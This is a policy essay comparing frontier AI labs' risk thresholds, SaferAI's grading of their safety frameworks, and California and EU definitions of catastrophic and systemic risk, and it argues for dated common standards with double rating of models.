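The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include all three labs, along with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. It also described a common structure in which one kind of threshold identifies a dangerous ability and another determines whether the safeguards make it acceptable to continue.

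The labs had not agreed on a number for how much harm counts as severe. They also disagreed about what to compare a model with. A lab can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools of a particular year, or measure only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is available now. Microsoft compares its models with current tools, including models anyone can download, and Meta asks whether a model enables an outcome that existing tools do not.

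The Frontier Model Forum warns that marginal comparisons can lead to "risk creep". Suppose a lab's threshold is a 20 percent increase in attackers' chance of success compared with the best tool already available, and each new model from any company raises that chance by 10 percent. No model crosses the threshold, but after eight models the attackers' chance has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). With a fixed baseline, the second model would have crossed it.

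A fixed baseline, however, could force a lab to hold back a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers can already download, while less careful companies keep releasing theirs. The Forum left the question open and suggested that common practices might help. But one approach it offered was for each developer to match the current industry standard, which would do little good if that standard was falling.

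### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and Murray's team at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each company received a score for each criterion, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

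| | Overall | Risk analysis, including thresholds | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 51% | 28% | 75% |

The last row is the most useful for judging a common standard. A company that copied its competitors' best provisions would score 75 percent on governance but only 28 percent on risk analysis. Most frameworks had few or no numerical capability thresholds, and none set a maximum acceptable risk in terms of both the severity and likelihood of harm. A standard assembled from what the labs have already written would therefore be fairly strong on governance but weak on risk analysis.

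Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They graded documents rather than behaviour, so a company with good habits and a thin policy would score badly. They checked whether a framework contained a threshold but not whether it was set at the right level, so a lab could score well with one set far too high. They also marked down wording such as "may consider", which rewards firm promises even if a lab is unlikely to keep them. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The team graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before Anthropic turned many of its commitments into recommendations.

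Graders don't share a definition of a good framework either. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Both sets of scores may be reasonable, but a reader's view of Meta would depend heavily on which set they saw.

### When the law supplies the definition

California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as one in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

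European law defines systemic risk more broadly and without a numerical threshold. The definition covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and can significantly affect the European market, including through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

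The labs have responded to these laws by writing separate compliance documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and its Responsible Scaling Policy expressly keeps its own definition of "catastrophic risk". OpenAI warns in its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is at least 20 times as many people and 100 times as much money as in California's definition. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could therefore be a catastrophe in the OpenAI document that uses California's definition but fall short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework.

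A lab can have two documents without being evasive. It may want its own policy to cover dangers that the law ignores, and OpenAI writes that its internal practices sometimes go beyond legal requirements. But an outsider who hears that a model's risk is "acceptable" needs to know which document that judgment is based on.

The legal categories have not made the tiers much more exact. OpenAI calls its cyberattack tiers "measurable thresholds", but the middle tier depends on "substantial" help to small organisations and on targets that are "reasonably hardened". OpenAI includes a heading for harmful manipulation because Europe requires companies to consider it, but describes its approach there as exploratory and sets no levels.

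California's penalties may even discourage precision. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A lab that promises to act when a model gives novices "meaningful" help has much more room to argue that it kept its promise than one that promises to act when novices complete 12 of 20 steps. A regulator writing the definition would not have this incentive to be vague.

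### The case for waiting

The best argument against setting a common standard now is that it would probably be wrong. Anthropic decided within about a year that its first threshold for self-replication was too low. If the law had imposed that threshold on every lab in 2023, labs might still be preparing safeguards for the wrong level of danger while they waited for legislators to amend it. The Pentagon had a similar problem with DRRS, which it spent years building before users had settled what they needed from it.

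A common standard could also be too weak. Twelve companies that score between 8 and 34 percent are unlikely to agree on anything better than what the best of them has now. Once the standard existed, a stricter lab would have trouble explaining to its investors why it should do more.

Dated editions of the definitions would make mistakes easier to correct. The body in charge could replace the 2027 edition in 2028, and for a year every lab would rate its new models under both. Suppose the 2027 edition requires safeguards if novices complete at least five more steps of a 20-step exercise with the model than without it, and the 2028 edition raises this to eight. With a new model, novices complete 12 steps instead of six. The lab would have to report that the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, and readers could judge whether the reason for the change was good enough.

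A case at Elon Musk's company xAI shows what double rating could reveal. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI put specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. A draft isn't a commitment, and xAI may have had a good reason to remove the thresholds, but if it had been required to rate Grok 4 under both versions, it would have had to explain why.

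Double rating works only if both editions define their thresholds reasonably precisely. If the old threshold was "significant" help and the new one is "substantial" help, the lab will give its opinion twice and probably reach the same answer.

Even a weak common standard doesn't stop anyone from doing more than it requires. The Pentagon lets each service collect extra data as long as it also reports the data required of all of them. There is a real danger that labs will do only the minimum, but many are now below any sensible minimum.

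Labs could also standardise their evidence before they agree on thresholds. They could run the same exercise with the same kind of volunteers, use the same older tools as a baseline, and state how they handle uncertainty. Each lab could keep its own threshold, but an outsider could then apply OpenAI's threshold to Google DeepMind's model. Some results would be too dangerous to publish, but labs could give those to government testers.
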